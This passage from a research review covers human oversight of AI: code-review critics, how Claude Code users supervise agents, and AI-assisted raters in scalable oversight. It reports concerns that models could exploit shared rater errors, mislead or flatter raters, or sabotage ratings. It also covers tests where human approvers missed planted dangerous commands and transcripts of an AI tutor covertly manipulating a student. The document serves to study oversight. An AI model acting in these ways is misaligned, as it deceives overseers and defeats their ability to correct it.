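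McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of written critiques. They did not test whether the team was better at deciding if an answer was acceptable, which is what studies of help for raters usually score. They also did not test whether training on the team's ratings produced a better model. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases into ratings. Training could then teach a model to exploit errors that all the assisted raters share.

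The critic appeared useful outside code too. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it flagged a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor rated answers marked as flawless similarly poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the critic's usefulness because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some contractors.

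### What followed

Much of the later work on AI critics leaves out the human reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, one language model writes a program and another reviews it. The researchers score the final program and count separately the errors the review fixed and the errors it introduced. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests Claude 5.5 models on patches that look plausible but are wrong. False alarms are still a concern, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

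Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a company study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close each request.

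These figures do not show whether AI comments made human reviewers more accurate. A developer may ignore a suggestion because it is wrong or because it is correct but trivial, and may also adopt a bad one. To measure accuracy, researchers need code changes for which they already know the right decision.

### Reasons, trust and complexity

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 34 people who knew Python, about half of them working developers, accepted or rejected nine real pull requests with advice from GPT-4o. Each participant saw three requests with only the AI's verdict, three with its verdict and reasons, and three that also had explanations attached to the relevant lines.

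| What the AI showed | Followed its verdict | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.7% | 3.41 |
| Verdict and reasons | 89.2% | 3.77 |
| Verdict, reasons and line-by-line explanations | 77.5% | 3.99 |

The AI's verdict always matched the project's real decision, so anyone who followed it was right by that standard. Adding reasons raised accuracy by 22.5 points, the only difference in agreement that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The line-by-line explanations earned the most trust but may have led people to overrule correct advice. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought the verdict contradicted it, and rejected the verdict.

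The AI was never wrong, so the experiment cannot measure over-reliance. Reasons might make wrong verdicts more convincing, as they did for the chest-imaging readers who used GPT-5 and GPT-4o. If reasons raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by the same 22.5 points as correct ones, they would still improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than half the time, but its errors would be harder to catch. Nobody reviewed the code without a verdict, so the effect of AI assistance is also unknown. A fault in the randomisation assigned some requests to certain conditions more often than to others.

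Gao and colleagues looked for differences by job role, programming experience and experience with AI, and found no consistent pattern. With only 34 people, they could easily have missed one.

Whether reviewers accept wrong code seems to depend more on how complex the code is than on whether they think an AI wrote it. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept proposed revisions, some of which were wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as written by a person or by an AI had no clear effect. Over-reliance on AI suggestions may therefore come partly from a general tendency to accept a ready-made answer when it is hard to check.

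Two other experiments varied labels. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, developers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but did not examine it more closely. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) varied whether the code's author was described as a junior or a principal engineer, and whether the author was said to have used AI. The job title affected reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not. That result concerns the author's seniority, so it does not show whether senior reviewers use AI better.

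### Felt and measured benefit

Developers' impressions of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong, though the best evidence concerns writing code, not reviewing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by the research nonprofit METR, found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). In a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Many developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.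 TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who seemed to gain most, compared with 6% overall.

### Supervising coding agents

A coding agent writes code, runs commands and fixes its own errors with little help. The user oversees it and may have to approve individual actions or step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to describe how this oversight changes as users gain experience.

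| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude could act without approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in experienced users' strategy, from approving every step to watching for problems. This is plausible, but the data do not show whether these users catch more errors, because an overseer could interrupt often and still miss the actions that matter.

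Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A user who approves every step can also stop a bad action by refusing permission instead of interrupting. Even as beginners, people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from those who left.

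Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring performance. It used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate each user's expertise at the task. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the success rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

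Expertise probably helps people notice and correct an agent's errors, but these figures may exaggerate its effect. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. The study also didn't compare these users with the same people working without AI, so novices may have gained more from the agent than experts did, even though they succeeded less often. But Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that novices who delegate unfamiliar work may not learn enough to supervise it.

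### Do people catch dangerous commands?

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports a direct test of accuracy. It had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the same commands through an automatic check. The published counts imply this breakdown:

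| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The human testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check blocked 89.0%. Together they would have blocked 89.6% if either could stop a command, so the testers would have added almost nothing. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the check's.

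The testers seem to have become less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after fifty or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests, most of which are probably harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. It does not report how often the check blocked safe commands in this test, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all the dangerous ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but points out that the automatic check let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

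People may oversee an agent better if they make fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. The higher rate does not establish that they judge plans more accurately, because they may reject a plan when they want something different, not because they have found an error. Anthropic could test users' accuracy by planting faults in plans, as it did with dangerous commands, and comparing how often users with different levels of experience catch them.

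## Forecasting: when averaging in an AI's forecast helps

Forecasters often average several estimates because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Whether a person gains by averaging in an AI's forecast depends on how accurate each of them is and how similar their mistakes are. In an experiment with ordinary adults, help from a language model reduced forecasting errors by about a quarter, even when the researchers told the model to be overconfident. The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best people, and in theory two equally accurate forecasters gain most from averaging.

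### Scoring forecasts

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over many questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

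Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularized the term through his research on how they work.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Let σ_h be the person's typical error and σ_a the AI's, where an error is the gap between a forecast and the best one possible with the available information. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the combined forecast gives weight w to the person and 1 − w to the AI, and neither tends to be too high or too low, then:

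expected squared error = w²σ_h² + (1 − w)²σ_a² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_hσ_a

The last term is the part of the error that averaging cannot cancel, because the person and the AI share it. Here are three invented forecasters who work with an AI whose typical error is 0.20, with ρ = 0.8.

| | Error alone | Error after an equal average | Best weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.30 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Forecaster who matches the AI | 0.20 | 0.19 | 50% |
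| Expert | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0% |

For the novice, the squared error after averaging is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0565, so the error is the square root of that, about 0.24. The same calculation for the expert gives a squared error of 0.0276 and an error of about 0.17. Equal averaging therefore helps the novice and harms the expert, although the AI's forecasts are the same for both.

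The expert should ignore this AI's forecast. Moving a small fraction v of the way toward it changes the squared error by about 2vσ_h(ρσ_a − σ_h), which is an increase whenever σ_h/σ_a is below ρ. Here σ_h/σ_a is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and ρ is 0.8, so even a small move increases the error, and larger moves increase it more.

The same rule applies in reverse. The AI's error divided by the novice's is 0.67, also below 0.8, so the novice would do best to copy the AI's forecast. A mixture can beat both the person and the AI only if σ_h/σ_a lies between ρ and 1/ρ. With this AI, the person's error must be between 0.16 and 0.25.

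An AI must be more accurate to help in an equal average than in one that uses the best weights. A forecaster with an error of 0.17 would gain slightly by giving this AI about 12% of the weight, but would do worse by giving it half. The correlation matters just as much. If ρ were 0.3 instead of 0.8, even the expert would gain from an equal average, with the error falling from 0.15 to 0.14.

Most people don't know ρ and may act as if it were zero. An expert who did so would give the AI 36% of the weight, which would raise their error to about 0.16. Averaging this way repeats the radiologists' mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, known as signal dependence neglect. Forecasters also need to know how accurate they are compared with the AI, which may be one reason better-calibrated people seemed to gain more in some experiments.

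### A careful assistant and a biased one

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether talking to a language model improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, they asked 991 adults from an online research platform to predict what six quantities would be at the end of the year. Participants could type any number and had to send their assistant at least one message.

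The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The researchers instructed the careful assistant to work like a superforecaster, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened, and the biased assistant to neglect such base rates and be overconfident. The control group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. Nobody worked without an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the assistants were better than no help.

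The first three columns of figures in the table show participants' average errors, in units of the control group's standard deviation for that question. The last two show how far each assistant's own forecast was from the truth when the researchers asked it directly.

| | Control group | With careful assistant | With biased assistant | Careful assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast |
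|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
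| Dollar in roubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | – | – |
| All except the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | – | – |

Over all six questions, the careful assistant reduced errors by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. But one question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate (its computing speed), distorted the comparison. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median answer in the biased assistant's group was about 100,000 times as high as in the other groups, which put it much closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

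### Why a biased assistant could still help

Even excluding the hash rate question, people with the biased assistant beat the control group. This may be partly because even a poor estimate helps people who have little idea of the answer. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and a guess can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a figure that is 46% too high is a great improvement. People know more about an exchange rate, or can look it up, and on that question the biased assistant's users did slightly worse than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance.

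The biased assistant could also have helped because its errors and people's errors sometimes ran in opposite directions. Its own forecasts were too high on all six questions, so where people tended to guess too low, as with the hash rate, pulling them upward would have brought them closer to the truth. In the averaging formula, this is like a negative ρ, which makes even an inaccurate adviser useful.

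Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped, because discussing numbers and uncertainty makes people think harder. The control group's assistant was weaker and also unable to discuss forecasts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversation from the value of the AI's numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism.

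The biased assistant made individuals more accurate but almost doubled the error of the group's median forecast. On the five questions other than the hash rate, the median's average error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. The median removes most of the effect of unaided people's wild guesses, because those fall on both sides of the truth, but it cannot remove an error that everyone has taken from the same assistant. Pathologists who share an AI's advice face the same problem.

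### Did less skilled forecasters gain more?

Schoenegger and colleagues expected weaker forecasters to gain more, but found no evidence that they did. Before the main task, participants answered three short questions, such as whether US petrol would rise above $4 a gallon, and guessed the other participants' average answer. The researchers ranked them on both measures and compared the top half with the bottom half. The gain from the careful assistant differed between the halves by only 0.004, with a standard error of 0.06.

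This test is weak because three questions are too few to measure anyone's skill well, and in the control group the "higher-skill" half was not significantly more accurate on the main task. The standard error is also too large to rule out a real difference. If the lower half gained 0.21, the upper half's gain could plausibly be from about 0.09 to 0.33. The sample also came from the general public, so the top half consisted mostly of ordinary people, not experts like the one in the invented example.

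A smaller experiment found large differences between users, but they had more to do with how people used the AI. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to work in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Only some teams had a language model, and each person entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted the people with a model into three groups by how they had worked.

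| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly copied the AI | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Went back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| The market's own probability | – | 0.035 |

Weighted by group size, the people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without. Most of them improved a lot, but the nine who wanted confirmation did much worse and would have scored better by always answering 50%.

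Among people without AI, those who scored higher on reasoning tests forecast more accurately (the correlation between score and error was about −0.45). With AI, that relationship almost disappeared (−0.10), as one would expect if many people were copying the same few models. People who tended to consider others' perspectives still had lower error (−0.32), but Ming tested several traits, and one result like this could easily arise by chance.

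Ming calls the study a pilot, and it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. The groups formed after the fact, so the nine successful users may already have been better forecasters. The confidence interval for the people without AI is also surprisingly narrow, from 0.144 to 0.150. This implies that their scores varied much less than luck on ten questions each would normally produce.

### Adding an AI to a market or a crowd

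When a formula averages the forecasts, the result does not depend on how people use advice. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined four language models' forecasts with existing ones on 4,974 questions. Most of the existing forecasts came from prediction markets or crowds of forecasters, and the rest came from statistical models. The language models answered without seeing the existing forecasts.

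The existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757 after a correction for over- or underconfidence. The best language model scored 0.0946, about 25% worse, but the combination scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the existing forecasts (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). Averaging in a weaker forecast can therefore improve a stronger one. The averaging rule also works for errors measured against the outcome, whose typical size is the square root of the Brier score. By this measure, the existing forecasts' error was 0.89 times the best model's, so giving that model some weight would help if the correlation between their errors was below 0.89.

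The gains were smallest where the existing forecast already drew on many people. The combined formula gave the language models about 20% of the weight on the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters, but only 3% on those with the most. On Polymarket, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* reports a test on 1,173 later questions, where the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance. The language models made their forecasts after the events, so their training data may have included information about the outcomes.

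The AI's forecast added about half as much value when the model saw the existing forecast first, probably because the model moved its own forecast toward it. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat the existing forecast, while their past record was somewhat informative (AUROC 0.68). Tiwari and colleagues use the AI only after at least 150 questions have resolved, far more than most people have in their own record.

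Averaging forecasts from several AI models helps only a little, because the models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors this similar, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because errors measured against a yes-or-no outcome include the luck of the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster.

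Weaker forecasters do not necessarily improve a strong AI's forecasts, even when their mistakes differ from the AI's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person decides if they disagree. If people are right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, this rule is right 74% of the time. That is better than a majority vote of three people (65%) but worse than the AI alone. The AI was also the most accurate, and the three-person vote the least, in all six of the paper's datasets, two of which were about geopolitical forecasting.

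### AI forecasters and superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. These results came sooner than the institute had expected. Its earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found superforecasters still ahead by 0.017 Brier points and gave November 2026 as the central estimate for parity.

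The benchmark's superforecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

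Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The people are ten of the platform's Pro forecasters, chosen for their records. In the second quarter of 2025, they beat a team of the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question. Metaculus reports that by spring 2026 their lead had fallen to 1.25 points, a difference that could be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the lead at 0.26 points for the summer. That summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

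In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest in August. A forecaster himself, he had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, and he now works with a company that makes one of these systems. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that its accuracy on other kinds, such as how one event would change the chance of another, has yet to be tested.

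Skilled forecasters had little reason to defer to earlier models. On the questions in Spiro's study, the Metaculus community's Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161, so giving the model some weight would help only if the correlation between its errors and the community's was below about 0.72. Spiro also looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models would have produced, but its general movement toward the truth could explain the whole shift. The test could easily have missed a small influence, and it does not show whether individual forecasters who used AI became more accurate.

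By the formula, if a superforecaster and an AI have equal typical errors and ρ is 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by 10%. But averaging in more forecasters helps only if they are good enough. In the summer tournament, the median forecast of all 274 AI systems lost to the Pros by 12 points per question, a much worse result than that of the best ten systems' median. Superforecasters could also stop being good enough to help. If ρ were still 0.8, averaging in their forecasts would no longer improve the AI's once the AI's typical error fell below 80% of theirs.

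## Checking the output of AI systems: which kinds of help improve human raters

AI developers pay people to judge their models' answers, and some have tested giving these raters an AI assistant. In experiments at Google DeepMind, raters became more accurate when they saw web evidence that an AI had collected. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose where the AI was right but fell about as much where it was wrong. In a later round, more practised raters gained little or nothing from the evidence. The clearest benefit comes from a study of court papers, in which law students with an AI assistant made just over half as many errors as those without one.

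### Why developers need human judgments

Developers use human ratings to train and test models. Training can reward faulty code when raters overlook the bugs, and false answers when raters find them plausible. Jain and colleagues warn that models may learn to mislead or flatter people.

Rating also gets harder as models take on work raters could not do themselves. Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker judge, such as a person, can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight, because "scalable" can also mean checking more outputs. Most proposals use AI to help the judge. A critic such as CriticGPT points out possible errors. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers. Task decomposition splits a hard question into parts that are easier to check.

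An AI could also do the rating alone, and developers already use AI raters. Jain and colleagues want to keep people involved because an AI that is better than people overall can still be unexpectedly weak on certain problems. They add that AI cannot work out what people want in completely new situations without consulting them, and that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the ratings. A person who just adopts the AI's verdict protects against none of these problems. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends testing whether any form of help does better than deferring to the AI.

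### First wave: routing sentences by the AI's confidence

The Google DeepMind experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters could search the web while deciding whether each sentence was factually accurate. The majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers on each sentence counted as correct.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts in five steps:

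1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. Give a verdict on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran this AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that reached that verdict.

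In the first wave, 475 people from Prolific, an online research platform, rated the sentences without help. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters and 87.7% for the AI.

But people did better where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain equals the share of sentences that went to people, multiplied by their advantage on those sentences:

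280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

The gain is about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, which tends to exaggerate the gain, but a range of other cutoffs also gave more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The routing rules for chest X-rays rely on the same advantage, since radiologists were also more accurate than the AI where it was uncertain.

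### Second wave: evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Routing leaves people with the sentences the AI judges least reliably, so the AI's help could easily mislead them. To find out which parts of its output were useful, the researchers divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the output, and the others saw different parts of it. The table shows how often individual raters in six of the groups were right on the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the published statistics.

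| What raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |
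| A case for each answer (debate) | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the net gain was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Evidence without reasoning or a verdict raised raters' accuracy by only 8 points where the AI was right. It did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of a few points. Overall accuracy rose by 6 points (p = 0.023).

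One likely reason for this pattern is that the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. Suppose it finds a page that gives the year a bridge opened, but mistakes this for the year construction began. A rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly, but one who also sees a confident explanation may not check. The AI's selection of evidence also seems to matter, because raters took the longest to work through raw search results and got no clear benefit from them.

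The advantage of evidence over other kinds of help is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and a p-value of 0.023 would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for nine comparisons. Evidence did clearly better than debate, but its lead over the versions with reasoning and verdicts could be due to chance.

The benefit of evidence may also depend on how hard raters try. The researchers offered additional groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. With the bonus, raters were right 68.9% of the time alone and 72.4% with evidence, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

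### Passages, explanations and opposing arguments

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off in an earlier experiment. Eighty crowd workers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which had read the same passages and was right 78% of the time.

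| | Correct overall | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

Raters shown explanations were 8 points more accurate than raters shown passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. With those differences, explanations lead to higher overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 19/27 of the time, or about 70%. ChatGPT was right only slightly more often than that, so the two kinds of help led to almost the same accuracy, although raters were much faster with explanations. Showing raters both reduced over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate than showing them passages alone.

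Evidence can help only if people read it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 crowd workers an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents per claim that they could open with a click. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with about 56% of those who saw an explanation.

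Yet the explanations did not make people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Participants accepted 36% of wrong verdicts with no explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept people critical, but every participant had that access, so the experiment cannot test the idea.

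Presenting arguments for both answers is another way to discourage blind agreement. It did not improve accuracy in Google DeepMind's debate condition. Si and colleagues found that opposing explanations reduced over-reliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than showing them passages did.

*Confirmation bias* reports a slightly more encouraging result. In its first experiment, 192 crowd workers answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could then discuss them with a language model that was right 75% of the time. They were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The difference came from questions the model had got wrong. But neither group did better than it would have done by accepting all the model's answers.

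In the second experiment, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Looking for evidence therefore does not always help people catch errors, perhaps because those who already expect an answer to be right give more weight to evidence that supports it.

### Third wave: more practised raters

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings for each sentence to take majority votes with evidence, so they reopened the evidence condition to everyone in the pool, including previous participants. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing those sentences to these raters gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

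This is 2 points higher than the 89.3% from routing with unaided votes, but those votes came from the first wave, before raters had practised on the earlier experiments. The difference may therefore reflect practice as well as evidence.

The third wave offers a fairer comparison because its four experiments ran at the same time and drew people from the same pool, with an average of 471 in each. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The table shows overall accuracy when the AI decided most sentences and a majority vote decided the 280.

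| Who decided the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First-wave raters, no help | 89.3% |
| Reopened pool, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third-wave raters, no help | 90.3% |
| Third-wave raters, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third-wave raters, with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Third-wave raters, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence now made almost no difference. Showing raters the full output, including the AI's confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

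Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the help as raters improve. This is plausible because unaided raters' accuracy on these sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, while the AI was still right on only 60.5%. The raters therefore had fewer errors for right advice to correct and more correct answers for wrong advice to overturn.

But the researchers did not randomly assign practice, so other differences between the waves could explain the change. People who kept returning may have been better raters from the start, and some had also gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Participants could join more than one third-wave experiment. Some unaided raters may therefore already have learned from the AI's evidence, or even seen it for the same sentences, which would make the evidence look less useful than it is.

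The drop in the benefit of evidence could also be partly due to chance. In the second wave, evidence raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.31, with a standard error of 0.14. In the third, the estimate seems to have been about 0.11, with a similar standard error. Because both estimates are imprecise, the difference of 0.20 only weakly suggests a change. The case that the full output became harmful is somewhat stronger, because its estimated effect moved from slightly positive to −0.32.

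The majority votes also don't show clearly how much raters improved. Third-wave votes were right on 85.8% of all sentences, but Jain and colleagues give the first-wave figure as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. The third wave had fewer ratings per sentence (3.6 instead of 5.5), which would make its votes less accurate. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could randomly choose which new raters practise first, then randomly give half of each group the evidence.

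### Nine kinds of question

Routing is well suited to fact-checking because the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered long stories, graduate-level science, obscure facts, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

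The researchers recruited 420 people to answer without help and had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times. They left out one source of questions on which the AI was 98.3% accurate, used part of the remaining data to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the human majority vote on 49.9%. The best rule reached 69.3%. This 0.4-point gain is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from zero.

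One obstacle was that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a rule that identified every such question would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The other was that the AI's confidence did not identify these questions well. On the deception questions, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5).

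People were relatively good at some of these deception questions, such as judging from transcripts whether an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a student do something unsafe. The majority vote was right on 83.3% of these transcripts and the AI on 81.7%, but they made different mistakes. People were better at noticing manipulation, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Routing by the type of threat might therefore work better than routing by confidence, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

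### Two candidate answers, or smaller parts

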